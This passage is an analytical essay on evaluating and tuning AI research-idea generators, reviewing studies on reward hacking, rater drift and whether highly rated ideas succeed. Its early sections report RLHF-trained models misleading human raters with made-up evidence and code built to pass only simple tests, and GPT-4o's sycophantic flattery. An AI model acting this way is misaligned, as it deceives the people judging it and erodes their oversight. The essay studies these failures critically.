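In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The team used 250 questions per task to compare each model before and after training, without telling the raters which version they were seeing.

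For the reading task, the team trained against two evaluators, one fitted to people's general preferences between chatbot answers and the other to judgments of similar arguments. They had too few human judgments of programs to fit an evaluator, so they imitated the students' habits by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong answers people accepted, before training | After training |
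|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained reading model produced more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that failed the full set of tests but passed the few the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become careless.

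There is a serious objection to these results. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code for ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and found that the evaluators in the reading task never saw the passage. The model in training saw only its opening, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough to answer the question, so in those cases the model could learn only to sound right.

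Researchers repeated the training with general preferences, but gave both the model and the evaluator the whole passage and used a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment found no improvement. When they gave the newer model the shortened texts, accuracy stayed near chance, so the missing text accounts for much of the difference. They did not repeat the other two setups or the human ratings.

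The original team defends withholding the passage as a realistic imitation of people who have no time to check a long source. Their reply is printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. That is a weak defense of a claim about standard training, and Fluri and his colleagues are right that the original paper doesn't mention the restriction. But withholding the passage makes the experiment more relevant to research ideas, because neither the people who rate a proposal nor an evaluator fitted to their ratings can check whether it would work. If training rewards persuasiveness when nobody can check the answer, idea generators are closer to the flawed setup than to the repaired one. Expert raters have some protection because they know their field.

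*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval and misleading language increased together. After training on feedback, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. In a test about products for sale, all four kinds of misleading language the study tracked became more common. In a test of political neutrality, empty rhetoric rose by about 6% and weasel words by nearly 10%.

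An idea generator can overfit even if the raters don't change. It could learn that confident claims or a fashionable method get high ratings, and keep getting them for years without producing better ideas.

### GPT-4o's sycophancy

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and to how recent the data was. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

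The new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. It completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would let such concerns block a release even when user trials go well.

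In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the model's sycophancy, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users, which is a problem of differing tastes rather than change over time.

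The case is good evidence that immediate approval can reward the wrong behavior, but weak evidence of criteria drift, because OpenAI has not reported the same people rating the same answers twice. The users in the trial may have liked the flattery while others disliked it from the start. People may also have enjoyed one flattering answer and tired of the twentieth without changing their standards. Or they may have acted on bad advice and learned that it was bad. Participants in the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues gave reasons of this last kind, attributing their lower trust more to checking answers against other sources than to the passing of time.

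### When the system changes its raters

An idea generator can also change the standards people use to judge it, because the evaluator selects which ideas they see. If the evaluator favors originality, a researcher who reads highly original proposals for a month may start to find originality ordinary and give it less credit. The tuned ideas would then lose their advantage in ratings, even though they were just as good as before.

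The researcher might instead come to think that good research looks like such proposals. Ratings would then rise month after month, and the gain would seem to last and even grow. Putting old and new ideas in the same survey would not reveal the change in the researcher's standard, because the researcher would judge both by the new one.

There is little evidence that seeing a tuned system's ideas changes raters' standards. *Who Validates the Validators?* and a study by Szymanski and colleagues both found that people's criteria changed as they read a model's answers, but neither compared people who had seen different selections of answers. To make that comparison for idea generators, a study could randomly assign researchers to use the tuned or untuned system for several weeks, then have everyone rate the same mixed set of ideas. If the two groups' standards diverged, developers could include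 some randomly chosen ideas in every batch and have new raters do part of each evaluation.

### Defenses

Developers can limit optimization by stopping early or by penalizing a generator for moving away from its starting point. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the settings. Stopping at the right moment requires a measure other than the evaluator's score, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends checking the finished system against human judgments not used in training.

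Another option is to fit several evaluators and average them. If each has errors with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *m* evaluators has an error variance of

*σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*m*)

If the evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five evaluators reduce the error variance by 40%, and no number of them can reduce it by more than half. Evaluators fitted to the same ratings are likely to share many errors, including any bias the raters have toward confident prose. Aouad and colleagues cite a study whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Giving old preferences less weight can also help, but only if people's preferences have changed.

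Ratings from new people and at later dates can show which failure has occurred. In this invented example, the tuned ideas scored 1 point higher than untuned ones in the ratings used for tuning. The original raters and newcomers then rated ideas not used in the tuning, with a different group of newcomers at each date.

| Raters | Lead in the same week | Lead six months later |
|---|---|---|
| People whose ratings tuned the system, and who kept using it | 0.6 | 0.3 |
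| People who have never seen its ideas | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The immediate drop from 1 to 0.6 points is due to noise, since the people and the date are the same. The lead is only 0.4 among newcomers, who don't share some of the original raters' tastes. Six months later, the lead among newcomers has fallen by 0.1, which suggests a general change in what researchers value. Among the original raters it has fallen by 0.3, and the extra 0.2 may come from what the system showed them. Measuring differences this small would take hundreds of raters.

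All three groups could still be wrong in the same way. If they all like confident proposals, the tuned ideas will keep their lead in every cell of the table, whether or not the ideas would work.

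## Whether higher-rated ideas turn out better when carried out

The result of an experiment doesn't depend on how leniently raters scored the proposal. If the ideas a system selects after tuning work better than the ones it would have selected before, a shift in leniency can't be the reason. The Duke study has no data on how ideas turned out when carried out, so the evidence has to come from other sources.

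However, an outcome depends on more than the idea. A good idea can fail because the person who tried it lacked skill, time or computing power. Many common outcome measures also depend partly on human judgment.

| Outcome | Does human leniency affect it? | What affects it besides the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | No | Skill and effort of whoever carries out the idea, choice of benchmark |
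| Blind review of the finished project | Yes, but reviewers can see results | Quality of the work and the writing |
| Acceptance by a conference or journal | Yes | Choice of reviewers, competing submissions |
| Citations | Not directly | Authors' reputation, timing, size of the field |

Acceptance and citations are also judgments, made later by other people. When researchers lose interest in a topic, they cite good work on it less, so an evaluator trained on citations can go out of date much as one trained on ratings can.

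### The blind rating of 2024

The best evidence on ratings and outcomes comes from a pair of studies at Stanford. In the first, Si and colleagues had 49 researchers in natural language processing each write one idea on a topic chosen from a list of seven. Their AI system supplied 49 ideas on the same topics, and the first author picked another set of 49 by hand from the system's output. A language model rewrote every proposal in one style to hide its source, and 79 researchers then wrote 298 blind reviews.

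On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but chance could explain both gaps. The hand-picked AI ideas scored 5.34 overall, about half a point more than the automatic picks from the same pool. Tuning an evaluator is meant to produce this kind of gain, but with 49 ideas in each set, the margin of error is also about half a point.

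The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. Zhang and colleagues add in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* that the system could generate many candidates and select from them, while each person contributed one idea.

The reviewers also disagreed often. When the team used half of each idea's reviewers to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed with the placement 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. By the same measure, reviewers of full papers agreed 66% of the time at one large AI conference and 71.9% at another.

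### The same ideas after three months of work

In the second study, published in 2025, Si and colleagues randomly assigned researchers ideas within their chosen topics. Of the 66 people who signed up, 43 finished, 19 with a human idea and 24 with an AI idea. Only one person dropped out because of the idea, which was too vague to carry out. Participants could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 researchers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, then wrote 181 reviews of the finished papers and code.

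| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before and after | Change | AI ideas, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78, 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65, 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00, 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38, 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas fell significantly further than the human ideas on all four scores. The human ideas serve as a control because reviewers may judge finished papers more strictly than proposals. The overall score fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and 0.63 for human ideas, a difference of 1.35 points (P = 0.004).

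The winner's curse could explain some of that. The 24 AI ideas averaged 5.38 overall as proposals, while the system's 49 automatic picks averaged 4.83. If the 24 came from that set, part of their high starting score was probably luck. But even if luck accounted for the whole 0.55-point difference, the AI ideas would still have fallen about 0.8 points further than the human ones.

The finished AI projects scored below the human ones on every measure, but the gaps were not significant when the team counted each project once. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that they were worse.

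The reviewers' comments suggest why. People who read only a proposal often assumed the method would work, and some said so. Reviewers of the finished papers could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run or lacked a comparison with earlier work.

Six of the AI proposals also included evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. One reviewer had singled out such a plan as a possible major contribution. Leaving out those six ideas didn't change the conclusions, but the example shows that reviewers can give a proposal credit for work that is never carried out.

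### How well ratings predict results

In the Stanford data, the AI ideas that reviewers rated higher before execution did not do better afterward. For choosing among AI ideas, this matters more than the difference between human and AI ideas. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. For excitement scores, it was −0.32 among AI ideas, so the proposals rated more exciting tended to become papers rated less exciting.

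These figures are too imprecise to show that ratings are useless. Combining the two groups gives a correlation of about 0.02, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.30 to 0.33. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* calculated a reliability of 0.415 for the proposal ratings, which limits the correlation to at most √0.415, or about 0.64, even if the later scores contained no noise. A true correlation of 0.3 would help someone choosing from a large pool of ideas, but a study of 43 projects would fail to detect it about half the time.

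Other evidence suggests that people find results hard to predict. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, showed researchers pairs of published methods and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers familiar with the topic judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right for 22 of 45 pairs, no better than guessing, but the team had deliberately chosen difficult pairs.

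In a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues describe in their survey, AI agents write new methods for seven research competitions, and hidden tests measure how well the methods work. Novelty ratings had almost no correlation (−0.06) with measured effectiveness. The ratings could still be accurate, since an original method can perform badly. But an evaluator fitted to people who reward novelty may do little to find methods that work.

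Experience from carrying out an idea can also improve it in ways a reader doesn't notice. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with rewrites that nobody had tested. A judge who saw only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and access to related literature did not prevent this. Without a test of the rewrites, we can't rule out that some of them really were better.

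None of these studies tests tuning. Si and colleagues compared human ideas with machine-generated ones, and no one carried out ideas chosen by a tuned evaluator and compared the results with those from an untuned one. Even if reviewers overrate AI ideas as a group, a better evaluator could still pick out the best of them. The studies do show that we can't assume higher-rated proposals will produce better results.

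A direct test would cost about $335,000 in labor, plus computing and reviews. The published P-values imply that the finished projects' average overall scores had a standard deviation of about 1 point. With that much variation, a study would need about 63 projects from each evaluator, or 126 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point gain from tuning. The labor estimate uses the follow-up's rate of $2,660 per project.

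### Whether AI proposals match what a field does next

A cheaper approach is to compare AI proposals with research that people later published. For *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models, which predict how an environment will change. Agents based on six language models searched this literature and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The team then compared the proposals with papers published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

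One measure, citation matching, is based on how many of the same earlier papers a proposal and a 2026 paper cite. The other, idea matching, divides each document into five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each 2026 paper, a language model checks the five most similar proposals and counts a part as covered if at least one of them shares it. The score is

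idea matching = total weight of the covered parts ÷ total weight of all parts

averaged over the 2026 papers. The weight of a part is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is how often human papers match one another on it. In machine learning systems, 28% of the human papers had a match for their problem, but only 4% had one for their approach. A shared approach therefore counts about two and a half times as much as a shared problem.

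Human papers scored only about 11% to 14% on idea matching when compared with one another. The AI proposals averaged 18% of the human level on idea matching and 26% on citation matching. Most groups of AI proposals were much smaller than the sets of human papers, which made matches less likely. But when the team enlarged some of these AI groups by 4 to 17 times, their scores rose only slowly and stayed well below the human level.

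The agents were better at identifying a field's problems than at finding its solutions. For example, one 2026 paper described retraining a large model to reuse the same parts, which reduced the overhead of moving parts in and out of memory. An AI proposal for the same problem was to leave the model unchanged and try to predict which parts it would need.

A proposal may match a field's direction only because it is fashionable, and a sound idea may have no counterpart because nobody has tried it. Published papers are also a selective standard, because researchers often abandon projects that fail. The benchmark's own results support the objection that a match doesn't show an idea is good. Llama 4 Scout, a model from April 2025, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from expert reviewers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched some of the fewest and got the highest ratings of the six models.

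Zhong and colleagues anticipated the objection and had 11 reviewers judge 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without telling them which were which. Each document got two reviews, and half the documents in each group had a counterpart in the other.

| Average score (0–100) | 2026 papers | AI proposals with a match | AI proposals without a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 39.2 | 37.9 |
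| Feasibility | 75.4 | 66.2 | 61.5 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 54.2 | 46.6 |

The team concludes that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. The evidence for this is thin. Matched and unmatched proposals differed by barely a point in overall rating. The gap in expected success was a larger 7.6 points, but each average comes from only 96 reviews. If individual reviews had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on that gap would be about 7 points.

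The reviewers also labeled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, so hiding the source only partly worked. Their ratings of expected success are predictions made without seeing any results, and the Stanford studies give good reason to distrust such predictions. The main defense against the objection therefore depends on subjective ratings, which the benchmark was meant to avoid.

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026), an earlier benchmark, scores each idea by the citations and publication venue of the most successful later paper it resembles. An idea that resembles none gets zero. A Llama model wrote 200 ideas, half of them with access to papers published before June 2023. The ideas written with access averaged 0.297, compared with 0.119 for the others, but a language-model judge rated the two groups almost equally (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10). Among the ideas written with access, those the judge rated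 as more novel tended to score lower on later impact (a correlation of −0.29).

That negative correlation partly results from the method, because a highly unusual idea is less likely to resemble any later paper. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity. The dates are also a problem, because the model's training data ran to December 2023 and could have included some of the papers the model was supposed to anticipate. One of the study's successes is an idea that resembled IP-Adapter, a highly cited paper from August 2023.

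### Evaluators trained on experimental results

Developers can train an evaluator on experimental results instead of ratings. Wen and colleagues collected pairs of methods compared in the same paper and labeled the one that won on more benchmarks as the better idea. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and let it consult papers from before June 2024. They tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than that cutoff.

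The trained evaluator was right 77% of the time, compared with about 52% for the same model without the training. Papers usually report new methods that beat old ones, so an evaluator could do well just by guessing which method was newer. When the team checked for this, accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won.

The evaluator therefore had a clear advantage on later research, but its accuracy on harder or less familiar cases is less certain. On the 45 pairs that the human researchers judged, it got 29 right, seven more than their majority vote, a lead that chance could explain. The team also tested it on 33 comparisons between a new idea and an existing method from the Stanford execution study, none of which had appeared online. It got 21 right (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

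The test covers at most about a year after the training data ended, and the paper doesn't report how accuracy changed during that year. Current knowledge may matter, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose knowledge ended in September 2021, reached only 53.7% accuracy after training on the same pairs. But it was also a weaker model, so its outdated knowledge may not be the reason.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) reached similar accuracy with a much smaller model. They trained it on results from public leaderboards, and it picked the better idea in 77.1% of new pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The training and test pairs came from the same years, so this figure doesn't measure whether the accuracy lasts. They also report that the model's skill transferred to ideas from other fields published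 from 2024 onwards.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) comes closest to testing whether an accurate evaluator leads to better choices. An Amazon-led team gathered over 2,600 records of experiments on training and running language models, then asked other language models to predict which untried changes would help. Giving them lessons from past experiments in the same setting raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by 0.27. When the models had a fixed number of choices over several rounds of experiments, the best improvement they found was 15.8% larger with those lessons and 11.6% larger with lessons from other settings.

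In these experiments, better selection produced better measured results without human ratings. But the experiments had a clear numerical goal, and the test used untried changes rather than research from later years.

Some systems learn from published papers without learning which ideas worked. In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) rewarded a generator partly for ideas that resembled papers published in 2026, after removing the papers' experimental results. They split the papers at random into training and test sets, so both cover the same period.

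### Evaluators trained on citations

Tong and colleagues trained an evaluator on papers published through 2024 to predict which of two papers has more citations, then tested it on 904 pairs from 2025. Raw accuracies are hard to compare between periods because one set of pairs may be easier. Subtracting the accuracy of the same language model without this training removes much of this problem. The table shows the resulting gains in percentage points for five of the eight models they trained.

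| Language model | Gain on papers through 2024 | Gain on papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 13.0 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 19.2 | 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 21.7 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 11.6 | 13.3 |

Most of the gain lasted into the following year. Seven of the eight models kept between 76% and 91% of their gain on the later papers, and Llama's gain grew. The decline in the other seven might reflect changing interests in the fields, but the 2025 papers had also had less time to collect citations, which makes their counts a noisier measure of influence.

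Reputation doesn't seem to explain the evaluator's success. The two Qwen3 models still gained 8 to 12 points when the team compared papers linked to the same professor or papers on closely matched topics. The larger model also picked the paper with the higher peer-review score in 88.5% of pairs from a machine learning conference, although it had learned only from citations. It had apparently learned to recognize something that both reviewers and later readers value. But both groups may favor fashionable topics, and their approval doesn't prove that an idea works.

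When given papers published after its training period, from August to December 2025, the larger version of the generator trained with this evaluator beat its untrained counterpart in 83.0% of comparisons. The smaller version did so in 76.0%. Both figures are close to those for earlier papers. But language models judged these comparisons, and Tong and colleagues have not tested any of the ideas in experiments.
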